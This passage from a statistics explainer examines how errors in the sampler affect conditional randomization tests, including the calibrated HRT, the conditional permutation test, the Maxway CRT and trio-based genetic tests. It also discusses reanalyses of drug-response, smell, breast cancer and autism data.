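The second term no longer contains the factor b, so a model that barely uses the feature can still give invalid p-values if its errors about the remaining features are correlated with the sampler's errors. Accordingly, Reyero Lobo and colleagues' bound on the type I error contains the full total variation distance, even for a good model.

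An accurate model helps in practice because it makes both a and b small. The table gives approximate type I error rates at the 5% level for three models in the two-feature example. The sampler is the same for all three, with a mean of 0.8·X_1 instead of 0.9·X_1, and the noise has variance 1.

| Model | 200 holdout rows | 1,000 rows | 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95·X_1 + 0.05·X_2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
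| 0.7·X_1 + 0.3·X_2 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 0.9·X_2 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Upper bound for any model | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A correct sampler keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% for any model, but when the sampler is incorrect, the rate depends heavily on which model is used.

The same error does more harm when the features are strongly correlated, because its effect depends on its size relative to √v. An error of 0.1·X_1 is 0.23 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.9, but 0.71 at a correlation of 0.99. Salem, who used TabPFN as the sampler, also found the highest type I error, 0.10, on a problem with correlated features, although two rejections in 20 tests are weak evidence.

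### Error rates on the HRT benchmark

On Tansey and colleagues' benchmark, a neural network outcome model with plain shuffling instead of a sampler reached an FDR of nearly 80%, against a target of 10%.

Tansey and colleagues then estimated each feature's conditional distribution with a mixture density network, a neural network that outputs a weighted combination of normal curves, in this case five. Using one network per feature greatly reduced the FDR but left it above the target. The calibrated HRT, which weights the resamples, brought it close to 10% with little loss of power.

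The size of the problem may be partly due to the choice of sampler. The features in this benchmark are jointly normal, and the best prediction of any one of them is almost exactly the average of the other 499. A flexible network with 499 inputs has to learn this rule from 500 rows. A linear model that gives the other features equal weight would probably have needed less correction.

### How the weighting works

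If the analyst knew the true density of each resample, a standard technique called importance sampling could correct the p-value. Each resample would get a weight equal to its true density divided by its density under the sampler, and

p = (1 + total weight of resamples with t_k ≤ t) / (1 + total weight of all resamples).

The true density is unknown, so the calibrated HRT uses a range of plausible values:

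1. Fit 100 conditional models, each to a bootstrap sample, which consists of rows drawn at random with replacement.
2. Draw the resamples from one of these models.
3. For each resample, compute its density under all 100 models, and take a low and a high percentile of the results.
4. If the resample does at least as well as the real data, base its weight on the high percentile. Otherwise, base it on the low one.
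5. Compute the weighted p-value.

Both choices in step 4 raise the p-value. Suppose four of 99 resamples do at least as well as the real data, so the ordinary p-value is 0.05. If those four each have a weight of 1.2 and the other 95 each have a weight of 0.8, the p-value becomes (1 + 4.8)/(1 + 4.8 + 76), or about 0.071.

Tansey and colleagues prove that, as K grows, the weighted p-value ends up at least as large as the p-value from the true distribution. The result holds if the high weights are large enough on average over the resamples that do well, and the low weights are small enough on average over the rest. The high and low values do not have to bound the true density for every resample.

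The implemented method differs from the one in the proof. The correct weight for a column is the product of the density ratios for all its rows, but the software uses their geometric mean. If each of 100 rows has a ratio of 1.1, the product is about 13,800, while the geometric mean is only 1.1. Using the geometric mean keeps the weights stable but makes the correction much milder than the theory requires. The evidence for the method as implemented is therefore mainly its performance in simulations.

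If a continuous distribution is correct, the probability it assigns to values below the observed one is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The method uses this property to choose the percentiles. It starts at the median of the 100 models and moves each percentile outward until a one-sided test no longer detects a harmful departure from uniformity. In most benchmark datasets, this gave roughly the middle 25% of the models' densities. The median alone still produced too many small p-values for irrelevant features. The middle 90% was more conservative than necessary, with an FDR of about 5%, but power was still 28%.

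### Reusing the observed values

The conditional permutation test depends less on the sampler, because it only reorders the tested feature's observed values. To make a reordering, Berrett and colleagues repeatedly divide the rows into random pairs and decide for each pair whether to swap its two values. For a normal feature, the odds of a swap between rows 1 and 2 are

exp(−(x_1 − x_2)·(μ_1 − μ_2)/v) to 1,

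where x_1 and x_2 are the current values and μ_1 and μ_2 their estimated conditional means. If the two means are equal, a swap is as likely as not. With v = 0.19, values of 1 and 0, and means of 0.9 and 0, the odds are less than 1 in 100, because the swap would produce two unlikely rows.

Only differences between the means appear in this formula, so the permutation test is unaffected if the sampler's mean is too high by the same amount on every row. The ordinary test would draw values that are all too high. More generally, the permutation test remains exactly valid if the estimated density is wrong by any factor that depends only on X_j, multiplied by any factor that depends only on X_-j, because these factors cancel when the same values are reordered.

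The total variation bound also applies to the permutation test. When each test uses the statistic that most inflates its type I error, the permutation test's excess error is no greater than the ordinary CRT's, apart from a term that vanishes as K grows. Berrett and colleagues simulated samplers that assumed a linear mean when the true mean was quadratic, cubic or S-shaped. Both tests rejected too often, but in many cases the permutation test's excess was much smaller. When the sampler was correct, the permutation test had only slightly lower power. The HRT can use such reorderings too, because the model and the holdout loss stay the same.

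Reordering does not correct every error. In the two-feature example, the sampler underestimates how strongly X_2 depends on X_1, so the reordered values would also depend too weakly on X_1.

### Adjusting for what predicts the outcome

A sampler fitted with the lasso typically underestimates the dependence between the feature and the other features, because the lasso shrinks coefficients toward zero. Li and Liu (2023) address this error in *Maxway CRT*, short for "model and adjust X with the assistance of Y".

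Suppose that X_j depends only on Z_1 and Z_2 among the remaining features, and that an outcome satisfying the null depends only on Z_2 and Z_3. A sampler that uses Z_1 and Z_2 is valid because it includes everything X_j depends on. A sampler that uses only Z_2 and Z_3 is also valid, provided that the statistic ignores the other remaining features, because anything else that influences X_j is then unrelated to the outcome and cannot create a false link. The analyst therefore needs to find only one of these two sets.

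The Maxway CRT generalizes this idea:

1. Learn a summary g of the remaining features that predicts the outcome, such as a lasso prediction together with the few strongest features.
2. Learn a summary h that predicts X_j, using separate rows that may lack outcomes.
3. Estimate the distribution of X_j given only g and h, which is a much smaller regression problem.
4. Draw the resamples from this distribution, and use a statistic that depends on the remaining features only through g and h.

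Li and Liu prove that the type I error is at most α + 2·Δ_x·Δ_y + Δ_small, where all three Δ terms are total variation distances. Δ_x measures how much information about X_j the summaries miss, Δ_y measures how much they miss about the outcome, and Δ_small is the error of the regression in step 3. If Δ_x and Δ_y are both 0.2, the product term adds 0.08 to the bound, whereas Δ_x alone would add 0.2 to the bound for the ordinary CRT. However, total variation distances grow quickly with the number of rows, and the product term is smaller than Δ_x only when Δ_y is below one half.

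If the HRT's model has the form bX_j + g(X_-j), its squared loss depends on the remaining features only through g, so an analyst could combine the two methods. A model in which X_j interacts with many other features would not meet the condition in step 4.

Li and Liu simulated 250 test rows with 500 remaining features and used the lasso for both regressions. When few extra rows were available, or when the same features strongly influenced both X_j and the outcome, the Maxway CRT's false positive rate exceeded the 5% level by much less than the rates of the ordinary CRT and the permutation test. Its power was similar to theirs on average.

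External data can improve the summary g. For example, hospital records may contain diagnostic codes for many thousands of patients but doctor-confirmed diagnoses for only a few. The analyst can then use the codes as a surrogate for the outcome when learning g. In simulations with 2,000 such rows and a surrogate related to the remaining features only through the outcome, the Maxway CRT's type I error was about 5%. The ordinary CRT and the permutation test had error rates above 7.5% in a linear setting and above 10% in a nonlinear one.

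Some statistics are similarly protected without the extra step. Shah and Peters regress both X_j and Y on the remaining features, multiply the two residuals on each row, and compare the standardized sum of these products with a normal distribution. Under some milder conditions, the test is valid in large samples if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. With 10,000 rows and mean squared errors of 0.001 each, the product is one hundredth of 1/n. The basic dCRT uses nearly the same sum. Li and Liu cite a 2022 proof by Niu et al. that the basic dCRT is doubly robust under weak assumptions. In Li and Liu's simulations, adding the Maxway adjustment to the dCRT statistic still improved its error control.

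Another remedy changes the HRT's statistic. Li and Liu describe a 2021 method by Sudarshan and co-authors that scores the columns with an equal mixture of two contrasting models. When the sampler is wrong, the mixture tends to fit the artificial values better than the real ones, which reduces false selections.

### Estimating and testing on the same rows

An analyst without extra data may want to estimate the sampler from the rows used for testing. The total variation bound does not cover this case, and simulation results differ. Berrett and colleagues found that the test became somewhat conservative in small samples. A likely reason is that least squares makes the real column's residuals uncorrelated with the remaining features and smaller than the true deviations. The artificial deviations have neither property, so their correlation with the outcome varies more, and the test rejects less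 often.

Estimating the sampler can also make the test reject too often. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate conditional randomisation tests with unknown covariate parameters*, test whole groups of features at once. In one simulation, a test that estimated the sampler from the test rows rejected 17.8% of true nulls at the 5% level, even though the features were normal, as the sampler assumed. The test failed because it reused the data, so the real columns necessarily reproduced the estimated parameters while the artificial ones did not.

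Lin and colleagues solve this problem by making the artificial columns reproduce the same quantities. For a single normal feature with mean zero, the method works as follows:

1. Regress the column X_j on the remaining features, and split it into fitted values and residuals.
2. Keep the fitted values and the sum of the squared residuals.
3. Replace the residuals with a random column that has the same sum of squares and is uncorrelated with every remaining feature.
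4. Add the fitted values back.

Steps 2 and 3 preserve the sufficient statistics for the unknown coefficients and variance. Given these statistics, the column's distribution does not depend on those parameters, so the real and artificial columns are exactly exchangeable under the null. In the simulations, the type I error was close to 5%, and power was close to that of a test that used the true distribution.

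The guarantee requires the features to follow the assumed type of distribution, such as a normal distribution. The basic method also requires more rows than remaining features, so it could not test the 500-feature benchmark on 100 holdout rows. For such cases, Lin and colleagues provide a version that uses a graph of which features are directly related. This version works with more features than rows if each tested feature has few neighbors in the graph. However, the type I error can rise if the graph omits a true connection.

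## What the tests found in real data

Nobody knows which features are relevant in a real dataset, so researchers cannot measure a test's power there or count its false selections. They can check whether the test leads to different conclusions than an importance ranking, and whether repeated runs give the same results. They can also add an artificial feature they know is irrelevant and see how often the test selects it.

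### A cancer drug and a smell

Tansey and colleagues reanalyzed data from two published studies. In both, the original researchers had fitted a model, ranked the features by an importance score and reported the top ones. The reanalysis used the same types of model but replaced the ranking with the calibrated, cross-validated HRT at an FDR target of 20%.

In the first study, researchers had exposed hundreds of cancer cell lines to PLX4720, a drug designed to block the protein produced by a mutation called BRAF V600E. The model, an elastic net, predicted the response from two kinds of features, gene mutations and gene activity levels. The table shows eight of the features, ranked by the average size of their coefficients.

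| Rank | Feature | Coefficient size | HRT p-value | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BRAF V600E mutation | 0.0975 | 0.00001 or less | yes |
| 2 | RP11-208G20.3 | 0.0715 | 0.0065 | yes |
| 3 | RP6-149D17.1 | 0.0665 | 0.21 | no |
| 4 | RNU6-104P | 0.0652 | 0.997 | no |
| 10 | HIP1 mutation | 0.0519 | 0.00001 or less | yes |
| 31 | FLT3 mutation | 0.0363 | below 0.0001 | yes |
| 358 | RIOK3 mutation | 0.0055 | 0.0049 | yes |
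| 672 | NTSR1 mutation | 0.0018 | 0.0002 | yes |

The HRT selected BRAF V600E, the one feature that the drug's design gives strong reason to expect. It left out five of the top ten features and selected 33 ranked lower. This disagreement with the ranking is unsurprising, because in the linear case the HRT's p-value depends on the sign of a coefficient but hardly at all on its size.

The fourth-ranked feature's p-value is close to 1, possibly because the elastic net gave it a coefficient with the wrong sign. The calibration also raises p-values.

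If the FDR matched its target, about eight of the 38 selections are false. There could be more, because Tansey and colleagues gave the sampler 100 principal components instead of all the remaining features, for numerical stability. These components are weighted sums that capture much of the variation in the features. If two genes are related in a way the components don't capture, the artificial values lack that relationship, and an irrelevant gene can look relevant.

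In the second study, several hundred people had smelled and rated hundreds of molecules. A random forest used chemical descriptors to predict how strongly each molecule smelled of "bakery". The HRT selected only one of the top ten features, the descriptor named after isovanillin, with a p-value of 0.0012.

The other nine results are weak evidence of irrelevance. Random forests had low power in the simulations, and five of the ten descriptors are named after vanillin or a close relative of it. If these descriptors nearly duplicate one another, each adds little information beyond the others, even if vanillin-like structure matters a great deal. Testing them as a group would better show whether that structure matters.

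### Filtering features before the test

Tansey and colleagues tested only features with an importance score of at least 0.001. This left 873 features in the drug study and 93 in the smell study. They applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure only to those features. They argue that the filter does not affect the guarantees because it uses none of the held-out data.

That argument is correct for a single split, but in the cross-validated HRT every row helps to fit all but one of the models, so the importance scores depend on the same rows that later test the features. In the drug data, an earlier filter had also dropped features whose absolute correlation with the drug response was below 0.1.

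The earlier regression of pure noise on one irrelevant feature shows how much such filters can matter. With two folds and no filter, its cross-validated p-value was exactly uniform. Suppose instead that the analyst has 400 rows and tests the feature only if its absolute correlation with the outcome is at least 0.1, or two standard errors. The feature passes this filter in about 4.6% of datasets. In those datasets, the p-value is at or below 0.05 about 71% of the time, because the same chance pattern that gets the feature past the filter also tends to lower its p-value.

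The size of the distortion in the drug study is unknown, but it was probably smaller, because the elastic net also used many other features and the test depended on what those features left unexplained.

The remedy is to give the removed features a p-value of 1 and still count them in the correction. Liu and colleagues proved that this is valid for any filter. It would have shortened the list of selections. If the drug study had started with 10,000 features, for example, about 17 of the 38 selections would remain, including BRAF V600E. In the smell study, isovanillin's p-value of 0.0012 is small enough only if the correction counts at most 166 features, but the researchers started with several thousand.

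### Five tests on the same breast cancer data

In the breast cancer study where they also measured runtimes, Liu and colleagues tested 164 genes in 1,396 patients with estrogen-receptor-positive tumors. They looked for genes whose activity is related to cancer stage, given the other genes' activity and the number of copies of each gene in the tumor. Because few patients had stage 1 cancer, the researchers combined stages 1 and 2 and compared them with stage 3. They set the target false discovery rate (FDR) at 10% and ran each method 300 times.

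The dCRT selected exactly five genes in more than 80% of runs and never fewer. A version that also looks for interactions did the same. The original CRT and the HRT each selected exactly three genes in more than 70% of runs. Knockoffs selected none in about 45% of runs and at least ten in the others. The table shows how often each method selected six of the genes.

| Gene | Original CRT | HRT | dCRT | Knockoffs |
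|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUNX1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| GPS2 | 100% | 24% | 100% | 53% |
| FBXW7 | 70% | 0% | 100% | 54% |
| HRAS | 14% | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| MAP3K13 | 6% | 0% | 100% | 13% |
| NRAS | 0% | 100% | 0% | 54% |

The original CRT and the HRT usually selected the same number of genes, but RUNX1 was the only gene that both selected in most runs. It was also the only gene that those two tests and the dCRT all selected in most runs under the stricter Bonferroni correction.

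The all-or-nothing results for knockoffs follow from their selection rule. The rule adds 1 to the estimated number of false selections, so a list of fewer than ten genes can never meet a 10% target. If only about five genes have a detectable link to cancer stage, knockoffs have to select several others as well or select nothing.

The 300 runs used the same patients, so their agreement shows only how much each method's own randomness affects its results. The dCRT had little randomness because it used a formula instead of artificial values.

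The HRT runs probably all used the same split into training and holdout rows, which left out the most important source of randomness. The HRT's p-value for MAP3K13 averaged 1 over 300 runs, so the lasso must have left this gene out of its model essentially every time. That would be very unlikely with a new split in each run, because the dCRT, which uses all the patients, gave the gene an average p-value of about 0.0001. With new splits, the HRT's list would probably have varied much more.

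Liu and colleagues also measured stability in simulations with 800 rows and 800 features. They ran each method on the same data with 50 random seeds. To compare two runs, they divided the number of features selected in both by the number selected in either. For the dCRT, this ratio averaged at least 0.9 at every signal strength. The HRT was less stable, and knockoffs were the least stable.

Liu and colleagues support the dCRT's selections by citing independent research that links all five genes to cancer. But they chose the 164 candidates from the genes that mutate most often in breast cancer, so similar research probably exists for many of the others. NRAS, which only the HRT and knockoffs selected, belongs to the same family of cancer genes as HRAS. The cited research also mostly concerns whether a gene plays a role in cancer at all, while the tests concerned its relation to cancer stage.

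### Planting an irrelevant feature

*Semi-knockoffs* adds an irrelevant feature to the Wisconsin breast cancer data, a standard dataset for comparing classifiers. The data contain 30 measurements of cells from each of 569 breast lumps, and the outcome is whether the lump was malignant. The added feature had a correlation of 0.6 with the original features but no link of its own to the diagnosis. The researchers ran each test with a random forest, a neural network and gradient boosting.

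The Semi-knockoffs test, which compares two artificial copies of a feature, selected some of the original features with all three models and controlled the error rate for the planted feature. It also selected a consistent number of features, while the results of other methods varied considerably with the random seed. Averaging over five random permutations slightly increased the number of selections. One version of LOCO, which fits the models with and without the feature on separate rows, selected the planted feature too often.

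The dCRT selected no features when it used a neural network or gradient boosting to predict the diagnosis from the remaining features. This contrasts with its results on the genes, where it used a lasso. One likely reason is that a flexible model can fit 569 diagnoses almost perfectly, which leaves little information about the tested feature in the residuals. The measurements also overlap heavily. They include the radius, perimeter and area of the same cell nuclei, so each one adds little information to the others.

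A planted feature is a good check of type I error if the researchers redraw it in every run. The proof of validity holds the outcomes and the remaining features fixed, so a single real dataset is enough. The estimate can still be rough, because in 50 runs a valid test at the 5% level has about a 10% chance of selecting the planted feature five or more times.

The check also covers only the planted feature. The researchers choose how this feature depends on the others, so its conditional distribution may be much easier to estimate than that of a real measurement. A test could handle the planted feature correctly and still select irrelevant original features too often.

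### When inheritance supplies the distribution

Genetic data from families mostly avoid this problem, because the conditional distribution comes from biology. In *Causal Inference in Genetic Trio Studies*, Bates, Sesia and colleagues (2020) developed a conditional randomization test for trios of two parents and their child.

Each parent has two copies of every chromosome and passes on a mosaic of them. The mosaic starts with either copy with equal probability and occasionally switches to the other. If d is the genetic distance between two neighboring markers, the chance that both come from the same copy is

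½·(1 + e^(−2d)).

For d = 0.01, this is about 99%. The test uses these probabilities to create artificial children of the same parents, which Bates and colleagues call digital twins. *Leveraging family data to design Mendelian Randomization that is provably robust* describes a simpler sampler for independent markers. A parent with one copy of a variant passes it on with 50% probability, and a parent with two copies always passes it on.

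A rejection in a trio study also supports a causal conclusion, unlike a rejection in an ordinary test of conditional independence. Suppose a variant is more common in Europeans than in East Asians, and Europeans have higher cholesterol because they eat more dairy. The variant is then associated with cholesterol without affecting it. But given the parents' DNA, the copy a child inherits is random and doesn't depend on ancestry or diet. Bates and colleagues prove that their test accounts for all such outside influences, including unmeasured ones.

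The test locates an effect by replacing only one region of the child's DNA and keeping the rest. In a simulation, Bates and colleagues combined real DNA sequences from people of British and African ancestry and gave chromosome 22 a single causal variant. The standard test for trios, which does not hold the rest of the chromosome fixed, reported variants up to 15 million DNA letters away from the causal one. The new test kept the FDR at its target.

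Bates and colleagues then applied the test to 2,565 trios from a study of autism. They examined one variant on chromosome 20, which an earlier study of about 45,000 people had linked to autism. The statistic counted how often affected children had inherited the variant. They didn't use a fitted model because they had no matching dataset to learn one from.

| Region around the variant | P-value |
|---|---|
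| 1 million DNA letters | 0.237 |
| 2 million | 0.146 |
| 3 million | 0.100 |
| 4 million | 0.017 |
| 5 million | 0.024 |
| Whole chromosome | 0.011 |

An analyst who starts with the whole chromosome and moves to smaller regions can stop at the first p-value above 0.05. This keeps the chance of any false rejection at 5% without a correction. Here the analyst would conclude that a causal variant lies within the region of 4 million letters. The earlier study had included the same trios, so this result is not an independent replication.

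The p-values for smaller regions are larger mainly because few children are informative. If the DNA inherited from each parent comes from a single copy throughout a region, the artificial child almost always has the same DNA there as the real child. A switch between copies occurs within a given million letters about 1% of the time, and each child inherits from two parents, so 2,565 trios provide only about 50 switches in the smallest region. Bates and colleagues calculate that even 100,000 trios would provide about 2,000.
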